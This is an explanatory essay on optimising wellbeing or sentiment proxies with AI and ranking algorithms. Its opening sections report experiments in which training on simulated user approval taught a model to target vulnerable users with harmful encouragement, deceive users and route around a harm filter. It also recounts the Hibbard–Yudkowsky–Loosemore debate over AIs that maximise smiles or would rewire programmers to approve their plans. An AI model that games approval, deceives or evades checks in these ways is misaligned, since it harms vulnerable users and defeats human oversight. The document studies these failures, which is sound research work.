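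A model acting as a therapist can learn to encourage theft even if most real users would not reward it for doing so. When Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users responsive to harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character, and behaved properly with the other 98%. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. A platform that keeps a history for each user can give the model that information.

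Targeted harm of this kind hardly affects an average. Suppose that 2% of users each lose 3 points of wellbeing and everyone else gains 0.1. The true average rises by about 0.04, so even a perfect measure of average wellbeing would show an improvement.

Attempts to fix the problem worked only in part. When Williams and colleagues made standard safety examples up to three-quarters of the training data, the therapist model was about as harmful as before but did better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often reduced the harm. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York, a tactic the filter was less likely to catch.

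No real people took part in these experiments, and the simulated users were deliberately easy to please. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic, but point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF made models better at convincing human participants that wrong answers were right. The results with simulated users also held for other models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial behaviour out of its analysis because its models were too weak for it, and warned that later models might not be. Two years later, the eight-billion-parameter model in Williams and colleagues' experiments misled the simulated users who rated it.

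More recent work treats sycophancy as an expected result of this kind of training. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for users' wellbeing, describes how emotional support can turn into endorsement. It cites press reports of people who told a chatbot that they were frightened by what they seemed to be finding. The chatbot kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting a mundane explanation, and relatives who read the conversations thought that ordinary supportive language had become part of the evidence for the delusion. Such reports can't show how often this happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway, but they do suggest that some real users resemble the ones Williams and colleagues simulated.

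### The dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky

Long before any of these systems existed, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed something close to a superintelligent mood optimiser. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wrote that laws such as "do not harm humans" are ambiguous, and he did not want a superintelligent machine looking for loopholes in them. He suggested giving machines emotions instead. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and might value measures such as health and wealth.

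Hibbard anticipated the composition effect when he warned that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. In the town of 1,000, the deaths of the 300 unhappy residents would raise the average from 5.8 to 7. Hibbard's model was a mother's love for her children. She values each child and directs effort wherever it is needed, but he did not explain how to turn that into a reward.

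Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a book chapter he circulated in 2006. A neural network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. An AI with that network as its values, and enough power, might then fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In the report's terms, the AI would have found the easiest way to produce an enormous error *e*.

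In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth. He argued that Yudkowsky's scenario requires an AI intelligent enough to take control of a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face, a distinction even the simple networks of the time could learn. Hibbard had also revised his own proposal in 2004 so that the machine would continually update its idea of happiness according to whether people agreed with it.

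Yudkowsky (2006), in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that Hibbard was imagining an AI that inspects its instructions and returns them if they are foolish. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote. He argued that a weak AI can't make molecular smileys, so nobody gets the chance to mark one as a mistake. Once the AI is strong enough to make them, correction comes too late, because a vast number of tiny smiles outweighs the programmers' frowns. He saw no relevant difference in the 2004 version. Even a perfect smile detector would not satisfy him, since an AI could then mass-produce real human faces fixed in a smile.

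Hibbard later found a different fault in his own idea. By 2008 he wanted machines to value people's long-term life satisfaction, which is a much better target than smiles. But Hibbard (2012) admitted in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that a machine with this goal would make people easier to satisfy. He called this the true error and considered the smiley argument moot. For anyone designing a mood sensor, this objection is more troubling than the smiley argument because it would apply even if *x* and *e* were zero. People would truthfully report high satisfaction because they would no longer want anything difficult to provide.

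In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), the cognitive scientist Richard Loosemore defended something like Hibbard's original reply. He attacked a family of such scenarios, including one in which an AI told to make people happy puts everyone on a drip of the brain chemical dopamine. If a person proposed this, he wrote, we would question their sanity, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent. He argued that a sensible designer would add code to check the AI's plans against what its programmers say they want. Yudkowsky had considered this and replied that the AI might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why an AI that has to check its plans before acting would not check that plan too.

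Loosemore blamed these scenarios on an assumption he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which an AI treats its own conclusions as beyond question. He argued that a really intelligent system would know that its reasoning can go wrong, and would take human protests as a sign that it had. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay, added that the AI goes berserk only if its designers rank efficiency above everything else, and that they could easily rank it lower. He expected safe systems to balance a large number of weak constraints, as human brains do, so that no single badly written goal could control the system's behaviour.

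Loosemore is right that a firm requirement to ask first would block the plan to rewire the programmers. His argument about fallibility is weaker, because a system can doubt its conclusions about how to reach a goal without doubting the goal. A chess program may be unsure which move is best, but it does not evaluate whether it should try to win. The AI could learn from human protests that its plan differs from what people want, but this would change its behaviour only if doing what people want were already one of its goals.

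### Understanding happiness and pursuing it

Much of the dispute comes from confusing whether a capable AI would understand what people mean by happiness with whether that understanding would determine what it does.

Hibbard and Loosemore have turned out to be largely right about what AI can understand. Today's language models still misread many faces, but they can discuss grief, consent and the difference between pleasure and a good life. If you ask one whether people who want to be happy are asking for a permanent dopamine drip, it will answer no. They learned such distinctions from enormous amounts of human writing, so Yudkowsky's example of a system trained on a few thousand pictures labelled "smile" no longer resembles how engineers build the most capable systems.

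A system may understand something and still not act on it. *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a page on the website for a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives the example of ChatGPT, which can explain that people with psychosis should take their medication and sleep regularly, but has talked some of them out of taking the medication. The website is arguing a case, though, and a chatbot might do this because it failed to notice that the user was ill.

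Williams and colleagues offer better evidence, because they could read what their model wrote before it answered. The model almost never reasoned its way to rejecting the harmful behaviour. It nearly always justified its advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, sometimes misreading the user's situation to do so, and was often willing to deceive people supposedly for their own good. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but this model had the relevant concepts, and training on approval changed how it applied them. The model was also a neural network, which is much closer to Loosemore's web of weak constraints than to the rigid logical machines he blamed, so that kind of design does not prevent the problem by itself.

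The same experiment tested a modest version of Loosemore's checking code. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each conversation was harmful, using its own understanding of harm and, in one variant, a written set of principles. The check reduced harmful behaviour in many cases, which Yudkowsky's argument gives little reason to expect. But it only filtered the training data, so the model being trained could still learn from harmful conversations that the check missed. A check that runs before every action, as Loosemore wanted, might do better, though its success would depend on how well it recognised harm.

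Engineers may not need to give an AI a perfect concept of happiness. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that we should aim for systems that follow instructions safely, and that the most important motivation for this is a readiness to reject rogue options. Such a system could tolerate errors in its idea of a good life, because it would not be reshaping the world to fit that idea. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that an AI would fill the galaxy with smileys. It helps less when a platform's owners have instructed the software to raise the mood score, because hiding gloomy posts is then an ordinary way of doing the job rather than a rogue action.

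The question of whether an AI understands happiness hardly applies to simpler systems. If X added sentiment to the score that ranks its posts, the software would optimise for sentiment without any concept of happiness.

### When a proxy holds up

A measure is more likely to keep tracking wellbeing if the optimiser searches only a few options. *Embedded Agency* argues that typical options are usually safe and that the danger lies in optimising too hard. Suppose one possible intervention in a thousand is a trick that greatly raises the score while harming people. An operator who tries five interventions at random has a 0.5% chance of finding it. A program that tries 5,000 has a chance of over 99%, and it will keep the trick because no genuine improvement scores as well. This is the main reason a council that compares three lighting schemes runs less risk than a platform that runs experiments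 all day.

Making the measure hard to manipulate also helps. Frey and Gallus suggest that the body compiling a happiness index should be as independent of the government as a central bank. They also favour using many indicators, since politicians would find it hard to distort them all in the same direction. A free press and an opposition make manipulation harder still. A platform usually faces few such obstacles. It owns the sensor, decides which accounts to count and controls what people see before they post, so it may be able to change *x*, *e* or the membership of *n* with little difficulty.

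The optimiser must also have some way to improve people's lives. A government can do so by reducing unemployment, but a program that controls only street lamps can at best make a street a little more pleasant. If its owners demand a large rise in the score, the rise will have to come from something other than better lives.

Improving wellbeing becomes more expensive as the easiest cases are dealt with. Suppose a council's AI can raise someone's wellbeing by one point for £100 in the easiest cases and £2,000 in the hardest, while prompting someone to post one point more cheerfully costs £500. If it always buys the cheapest point, it will start with real improvements, and the score and wellbeing will rise together. Once the remaining cases cost more than £500 each, it will switch to prompting, and the score will keep rising at £500 per point without further gains in wellbeing. A successful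 trial in the first year would not have shown that this switch was coming.

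## Can such a system change how people feel?

Changing a feed can change how people feel while they are reading it. In experiments that asked people how they felt, the average effects were mostly small, and there is little evidence that they lasted. The best-known experiment inferred people's moods from the words they posted rather than asking them.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

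From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment, which tested whether people catch emotions from their friends' posts without direct contact. Kramer worked at Facebook, and Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University.

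A post counted as positive if it contained at least one positive word from the LIWC dictionaries, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. By this test, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative. One group of users saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time someone in the first group opened the feed, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. A post left out once could still appear on a later visit, and anyone could find it on the page of the friend who posted it.

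Each group needed its own control group, because hiding emotional posts also makes the feed shorter. A user who lost 10% of positive posts lost 4.68% of the whole feed, so a matching control user lost 4.68% of posts at random.

The outcome was the percentage of positive and negative words in people's own status updates that week, counted with the same dictionaries. In the table, *d* is the difference between a group and its control group, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people normally differ.

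| What the feed lost | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | −0.1 percentage points (*d* = 0.02) | +0.04 points (*d* = 0.001) |
| Negative posts | +0.06 points (*d* = 0.008) | −0.07 points (*d* = 0.02) |

These effects are tiny. Participants wrote about 200 words each during the week, so a drop of 0.1 percentage points means roughly one positive word fewer every five weeks. The effect on how much people wrote was larger, as people shown fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their controls, a difference of six or seven words over the week.

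Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotional states had spread from person to person, but their data show only that people's words had changed. Someone whose feed looks gloomy may hold back a joke out of tact, and someone who sees few complaints may keep their own to themselves. Their posts would then change in the way the experiment found, even if they felt no different.

The paper argues that people were not simply copying their friends' words, because hiding negative posts also led them to use more positive words. This is a reasonable argument, but it does not rule out the possibility that people changed their use of both positive and negative words out of tact. The paper also says that LIWC scores correlate with self-reported wellbeing, but the later studies by Kross and colleagues found that counting emotion words in Facebook posts did not predict how the writers felt.

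The same problem affects the experiment's most interesting claim, that friends' good news doesn't make people miserable by comparison. Some psychologists had suggested that it does. If so, hiding positive posts should have cheered users up, but their words became more negative. However, a jealous user may well type "Congratulations, so happy for you!", which LIWC would count as positive. The analysis also covered only people who posted at least once that week, so it left out anyone who felt too low to post.

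Other studies of contagion have the same gap. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used the weather as a natural experiment. Rain in one city changed the emotional content of status updates there and of updates by friends in cities where it was not raining. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, observed a random sample of Twitter users for a week without manipulating anyone. Both studies measured the emotions in people's posts, so they are evidence that expression spreads, but only indirect evidence that feelings do.

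### The dispute over consent

The Facebook paper caused an outcry among researchers and in the press. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics complained mainly that participants had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms of service and that the study had not gone through meaningful outside ethical review. Kramer and colleagues had written that accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy amounted to informed consent. Cornell's review board had decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

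The journal did not retract the paper. Verma (2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US government's rules for research on people. Verma still called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

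The paper describes the experiment as one of the tests Facebook continually runs on its ranking algorithm. That is a fair point in the company's defence, since no version of the feed was neutral and users never chose the ordinary one in any detail. It is also worrying, because Facebook could have run the same experiment, kept the results to itself and probably faced no criticism.

### Experiments that asked people how they felt

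The clearest evidence that ranking affects feelings comes from the platform X. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,256 American users for ten days each during the 2024 election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed, and a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

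For the first three days, the extension left everyone's feed unchanged. For the next seven, it moved these hostile posts far down the feed for some users and added about 11 a day for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. Users occasionally saw a coloured post with a slider for rating their emotions from 0 to 100. The table shows the average change compared with the control group, with 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data).

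| Change to the feed | Angry | Sad |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) |
| More hostile posts (529 people) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. Three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

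The sliders appeared close to where the extension had removed or added a hostile post, so people reported their feelings within moments of reading. A survey the day after the experiment ended found no significant effect on emotions, and Piccardi and colleagues infer that the effects were probably short-lived. However, this survey used a five-point scale to ask how often people had felt each emotion while reading social media over the past week. Such a coarse question could easily miss a difference of five points in a hundred. Attitudes still differed in the final survey, where people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale (0.2 to 4.1).

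The changes had no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. A platform that tracked only those figures would not have noticed that some users had become angrier.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, examined Twitter's ordinary ranking in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they took the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled these together and asked the user how each tweet made them feel.

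The algorithm's tweets increased every emotion the researchers asked about. Anger rose by 0.27 standard deviations, anxiety and happiness by 0.12 each, and sadness by 0.09. For each emotion, a difference this large would occur by chance at most 0.3% of the time. The researchers had expected the tweets to make people happier and less angry, since platforms tend to keep the algorithms that bring users back. A score that subtracts negative feeling from positive, like the Austrian one, would miss part of this effect, because the rise in happiness would offset some of the rise in negative feeling.

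Users were slightly more likely to want tweets like the ones the algorithm chose (0.06 standard deviations), but less likely to want its political tweets (−0.18). Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. Compared with the algorithm's choices, these tweets made people happier and less angry, sad and anxious. Part of that improvement comes from how the feed was built, since people tend to want more of whatever has just pleased them.

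A drawback of the third feed was that it mainly reduced hostility towards the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A platform that gave people what they said they wanted might improve their mood partly by showing them less criticism of their own side.

Mood over several weeks is different from reactions to single tweets, and the largest experiment on it removed the feed altogether. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues describe the experiment in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025). Before the 2020 American election, they recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for money. They paid 27% of them to stay away for six weeks and the rest, the control group, for only the first week. Afterwards they asked everyone how often they had felt happy, depressed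 or anxious during the past four weeks.

Leaving Facebook improved a combined index of these feelings by 0.060 standard deviations, with a 95% range of roughly 0.03 to 0.09. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, with a range of roughly 0.01 to 0.07, but this was not significant at the study's threshold after correcting for the many outcomes tested. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. It is about a fifth of the average effect of psychological interventions such as mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy.

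This experiment does not isolate the effect of ranking, since people who left also lost their friends' news and photographs. It also does not compare social media with life offline, because participants spent about three-quarters of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, and all the time they saved by leaving Instagram, on other apps. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, so its participants may differ from other users in ways that weighting cannot correct.

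### What X's algorithm does to its users

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, came closest to checking an optimised feed against a separate measure of wellbeing. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of accounts they followed. They asked the users about their life satisfaction before and after.

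People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged with X, by 0.14 standard deviations, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21). Their wellbeing fell by 0.033 standard deviations (*p* = 0.34), and the wellbeing of people who switched the other way fell by 0.010 (*p* = 0.63). Chance could easily produce changes of either size.

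The algorithm could still affect wellbeing despite these results. The first *p*-value implies that switching it on has an effect between a rise of about 0.04 and a fall of about 0.10, so the harm could be as large as the benefit of leaving Facebook. The second implies that switching it off has an effect between a rise of 0.03 and a fall of 0.05, so a benefit as large as that of leaving Facebook is unlikely, at least within seven weeks.

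Switching the algorithm off did not reverse its political effects either. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and users who switched it off kept following the accounts they had found through it. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may have differed in other ways. But the finding suggests that an algorithm can keep affecting what people see after they switch it off.

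A second study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the feed with what users say they care about. In September and October 2024, 715 American users completed a questionnaire on 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and installed an extension that recorded their feeds. Posts from the accounts they followed tended to reflect their values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with their values than posts that matched them (Stanford University, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, 2026).

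The researchers attribute this to replies. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they often reply to object. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from likes. According to the researchers' article in Fast Company Middle East, the tendency was stronger for Democrats because they objected more to the posts they replied to. The researchers call the result "runaway feedback loops", but their study was observational, and they did not observe a loop developing. They also did not ask users how they felt, and some may enjoy arguing with people whose values they reject.

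X did not answer a request for comment, but 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a response posted by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Bier confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but said this was "no longer true". X had known that angry replies caused people to see more of the same content, so in July 2026 it made predicted replies count fifteen times as much when the post came from a friend. Bier said this change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. His post gave no data to support the figure, but his account of the cause agrees with the researchers'.

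Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that X also began boosting users' replies in their friends' comment sections that month. The experiments on X tested versions of the feed from 2023 and 2024, and X has since changed how it treats one of the signals that mattered most.

Stanford University also describes a browser extension from Epstein's team that re-ranks a feed by the user's stated values. Epstein warns that it could just echo people's tastes, much as the feed of tweets users said they wanted did in the study by Milli and colleagues.

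### Small averages in large populations

An effect too small for anyone to notice can still add up across a population. Allcott and colleagues calculate that the average improvement in their two experiments is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". On a platform with 300 million users, that would be about 11 million people. Kramer and colleagues make a similar argument about their smallest effect. They say it would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day on Facebook in early 2013, though that total doesn't measure how people felt.

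A small shift in average mood can matter most at the extremes. Suppose mood follows a bell curve and everyone's mood falls by 0.06 standard deviations. The share of people more than two standard deviations below the old average would rise from 2.3% to 2.6%. Among 300 million users, that is about a million more people in a very bad state.

Multiplying the estimated effect by the number of people also multiplies any error in the estimate. If the true effect is half the estimate, the true total is half the calculated total. If 300 million people left Facebook together, the result could also differ from what happened when a few thousand left and their friends stayed.

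An average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone felt very slightly better, or that 6% of people improved by a full standard deviation and the rest did not change. It could also mean that 53% improved by a full standard deviation and 47% got worse by the same amount. Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 standard deviations, while the estimates for other groups were less than half as large. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirmation. Comparing groups by age and gender would also miss people who are vulnerable for other reasons, such as the 2% of simulated users whom Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to recognise and exploit.

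### From one experiment to a continuing loop

None of these studies optimised mood. Facebook hid posts according to a fixed rule, Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostility, and X's algorithm optimised for engagement. No experiment repeatedly adjusted a feed to raise a sentiment score while separately tracking how people's lives were going. The results show that some changes to a feed can affect feelings, but not how far a system could shift them through repeated adjustments.

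How far it could push them depends largely on how quickly each effect fades. Suppose a platform makes a change every week that improves mood by *d*, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives from one week to the next. In the long run, the total effect approaches

*d* / (1 − *r*).

If *d* is 0.02 standard deviations and half of the effect survives each week, the total levels off at 0.04, which hardly anyone would notice. If 95% survives, the total reaches 0.4, more than the average psychological intervention achieves. A one-week experiment can estimate *d* but provides almost no information about *r*. The final survey by Piccardi and colleagues hints that *r* is low for anger, but the lasting change in whom X users followed suggests that *r* is much higher for what people see.

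A continuing loop could also change *d*. Software that tailors its changes to each user could make *d* larger than in an experiment that treats everyone alike. But people may tire of cheerful posts or stop trusting them, which would shrink *d*.

Other users adapt as well. If a feed rewards angry posts, people may learn to write more of them, and those posts will also appear in their followers' chronological feeds. An experiment that compares the two feeds would then underestimate the algorithm's effect, because both contain posts that the algorithm encouraged. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their study, though they note that other research has not found long-term changes in users' beliefs.

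To measure the whole loop, a platform would have to assign entire communities, rather than scattered individuals, to a feed that optimises sentiment, and run it for many months. It would also have to repeatedly ask a random sample of each community, including people who had stopped posting, how they felt, without letting the ranking software use their answers.

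## How do people change what they express when they are watched?

People who know they are being monitored tend to say less about sensitive subjects, and people whose jobs depend on seeming cheerful act cheerful. In most experiments the average effect is small, and some studies find none. But a small effect can distort a mood score, because the people who go quiet or force a smile are likely to be those with something to complain about. Researchers call any change in behaviour caused by measurement *reactivity*.

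### Three ways to hide a feeling

Someone who doesn't want to reveal a feeling can withhold it by saying nothing. They can disguise it by changing the subject, or by using irony that only their friends will understand. Or they can perform a feeling they don't have. The effect on a mood score depends on which they choose.

Suppose software scores posts from −1 to 1. Sixty contented people post at 0.5 and forty angry people post at −0.5, so the average is 0.1. Twenty of the angry people then find out about the software. If they stop posting, the average rises to 0.25, since it no longer includes them. If they post about the weather instead, at 0, it rises to 0.2, and if they imitate the contented people, it rises to 0.3. An analyst could notice that people had stopped posting, because the number of posts would fall from 100 to 80, but the other two responses leave the number unchanged. Irony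 is especially hard for the software to score, since it may give 0.5 to a sarcastic post praising the government that human readers would understand as criticism.

The economist Timur Kuran studied how people change the opinions they express when others are watching, and coined the term *preference falsification* in 1987, according to doc.surf's *Preference falsification*. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes a definition in which a private preference is what someone would express without social pressure, and a public preference is what they convey to others. People falsify their preferences when they choose a public preference that differs from their private one to fit in with what they think others want. Unlike a white lie, this means they lose something themselves. If enough people do it, a policy that most of them dislike can look popular, which gives each of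 them another reason to keep quiet.

In 1979 the sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the idea of *emotional labour*, the work of producing or suppressing feelings because a job requires it. Flight attendants, her best-known example, have to stay warm towards rude passengers. Hochschild distinguished surface acting, in which workers change only their face and voice, from deep acting, in which they try to feel what the job demands. Both change expressed affect, but deep acting may change felt affect too. A rising mood score in an office might therefore mean that staff have talked themselves into feeling better during working hours, which the score would not distinguish from the effect of a pay rise.

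### Do people go quiet?

A *chilling effect* occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear it will look suspicious. In the best-known study of this effect, *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014. During that period, in June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which revealed the agency's mass surveillance of the internet.

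Average monthly visits fell by 19% after the disclosures. When Penney allowed for the earlier trend, the immediate drop was over 30%. But this figure included the article on Hamas, whose readership rose sharply during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the immediate drop was 24%, and visits went from growing each month to declining. Visits to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15% that month, so only about nine percentage points of the drop were specific to these subjects. The lasting decline is less certain, because it appears only in the analysis without the Hamas article.

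Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid such subjects if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), slightly on the unlikely side. A later account of the research, *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, puts the number of people affected at tens of millions or more. Page views can't establish that, because one reader may open an article many times.

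The NSA was already collecting this traffic before June 2013, and readers changed their habits only when they found out. A secret mood sensor would likewise not change what people express until they learned about it.

Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State in Iraq and reminded some of them of government surveillance. Among those who supported or tolerated surveillance, who were most of the participants, the reminder made people more willing to speak when they thought the majority agreed with them and less willing when they thought it did not. If moods work like opinions, monitoring will exaggerate whatever mood people believe to be normal. Discontented people would go quiet in a town with a reputation for happiness, and contented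 people might go quiet in an angry one.

Stoycheff varied a website's privacy policy in a later experiment with 540 Americans. Some versions mentioned cookies, which track visitors, and others mentioned content moderation. Both kinds made people feel worse, but only the ones that mentioned cookies made them more cautious about political expression. Adding a national security justification reduced some of the fear but not the caution. A notice that a mood sensor is operating might therefore lower people's mood slightly and make them less likely to show it.

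People risk more by expressing their views in an authoritarian country. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. Some first read a reminder that the government could access information about their online activity, some read an assurance that encryption protected their answers, and the rest read neither. All of them then answered questions about whether it was justified to protest for political change, to help Russia avoid sanctions, and to invade Ukraine.

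Without any reminder, about 30% of people chose "prefer not to answer". The reminder raised this share by 3.3 percentage points on average. The increase was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among those who did not, perhaps because the first group knew better which answers were dangerous. The privacy assurance made no measurable difference, so an operator who has frightened people into silence may not be able to get them to answer again by promising confidentiality.

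The reminder's effect on the visible balance of opinion depended on who stopped answering. Among people who answered the question about protest, 45% were in favour without the reminder and 44% with it, because both sides had stopped answering in similar proportions. On the invasion, apparent support rose from 37% to 40%, because the people who declined to answer were mostly those who would have called it unjustified. This second result is tentative, since the rise in refusals on that question was only marginally significant.

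In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) sent 827 internet users in Switzerland 19 news articles over six weeks, on everyday subjects such as health apps and online dating. For each article, they randomly assigned each person a version that mentioned data collection or one that didn't. For example, one version covered a new abortion ban in some US states, and the other described women deleting their period-tracking apps because of the ban. They told participants that the study was about reading the news.

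After reading articles about data collection, people were less comfortable sharing their opinion, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of feeling comfortable fell by 13% for searching for information on the subject and by 23% for answering a personal question. However, the articles raised their sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on another five-point scale. Some of their discomfort may therefore have come from the particular dangers the articles described, not from a general feeling of surveillance.

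The same experiment gives some evidence that people get used to monitoring. Comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.013 points from one article to the next, or 0.23 points over the six weeks, which is more than a single surveillance article lowered it. But participants may just have been getting used to the questionnaire, and they became less comfortable disclosing personal information over the same period. People who happened to receive more surveillance articles were not clearly more guarded overall, except about searching.

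Festic and colleagues also list earlier studies that found little or no effect. After Germany introduced a law against online hate speech, researchers examined over 7 million comments on ten Facebook pages. Slightly more comments disappeared, but the researchers found no sign of self-censorship in the amount or tone of what people wrote. In an experiment with 500 Austrian students, teaching them about data collection did not make them more cautious. In Hong Kong, a survey of 504 people before and after the national security law came into force found no direct effect on expression. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law, but they protected their privacy more and became more politically active. The Hong Kong result is hard to interpret, though, because frightened people may also hide their fear from a survey.

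Most of this research is about opinions and information, and very little of it measures a mood score before and after people learn that the score exists. In 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies to bid for work that included analysing whether social media posts were positive, neutral or negative, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026). The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants Congress to stop federally funded police forces from running sentiment analysis on whole populations. It argues that such systems flag viewpoints instead of actions, and so discourage criticism. The experiments support that worry but suggest that the average person would become only a little more careful. Critics with more to lose, such as foreign students whose visas depend on the government, might react much more strongly.

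### Monitored workers and pupils

Employees can rarely avoid a sensor at work, and they usually know what it is meant to detect. Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Nazanin Andalibi have identified harms to workers from emotion recognition, ranging from stress to lost income, according to a University of Michigan article. They interviewed fifteen workers, six of whom knew that such software was monitoring them.

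One of the six answered calls for a customer service department. When the software rated her as not perky enough, it prompted her to smile more. Another taught school classes online while software analysed her face and voice for her performance record. She lowered her voice and kept her face from showing, for instance, that she disagreed with an automated lesson plan. Her employer told teachers they might not be rehired if they did not express themselves in the right way. Eventually she felt she was not allowed to be angry at work, even if she hid it, which goes beyond surface acting.

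Staff at a call centre that analysed webcam recordings complained about the system constantly, but only face to face, where nothing would record them. The employer's data would therefore not have shown how unhappy they were with the monitoring, which was one of their biggest complaints.

Fifteen interviews can't show how common any of this is, and nine of the workers were imagining how they would respond. In a separate study, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues found that workers expected either to conform, by acting out the required emotions, or to refuse, for example by quitting. Both would raise the average score, and an employer who judged the software by that score would conclude that it had improved morale.

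There is even less evidence from schools. In 2018 a secondary school in Hangzhou, in eastern China, installed classroom cameras that scanned pupils about every 30 seconds and classified their expressions and behaviour. One pupil told reporters that he no longer dared to let his mind wander in lessons he disliked. He might have been learning more or learning to look attentive. Finding out would have required a test of what pupils had learned, preferably with a similar class without cameras for comparison.

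### Can people pretend to be unhappier than they are?

Fear mostly makes people look more content than they are, but some people have reason to look less content. Frey (2012), in *Happiness And Public Policies*, argues that people answer happiness surveys truthfully as long as nothing depends on their answers. He expects that once happiness becomes an official goal, the government's opponents will understate theirs and its supporters will overstate theirs, like the two neighbours in his paper with Gallus.

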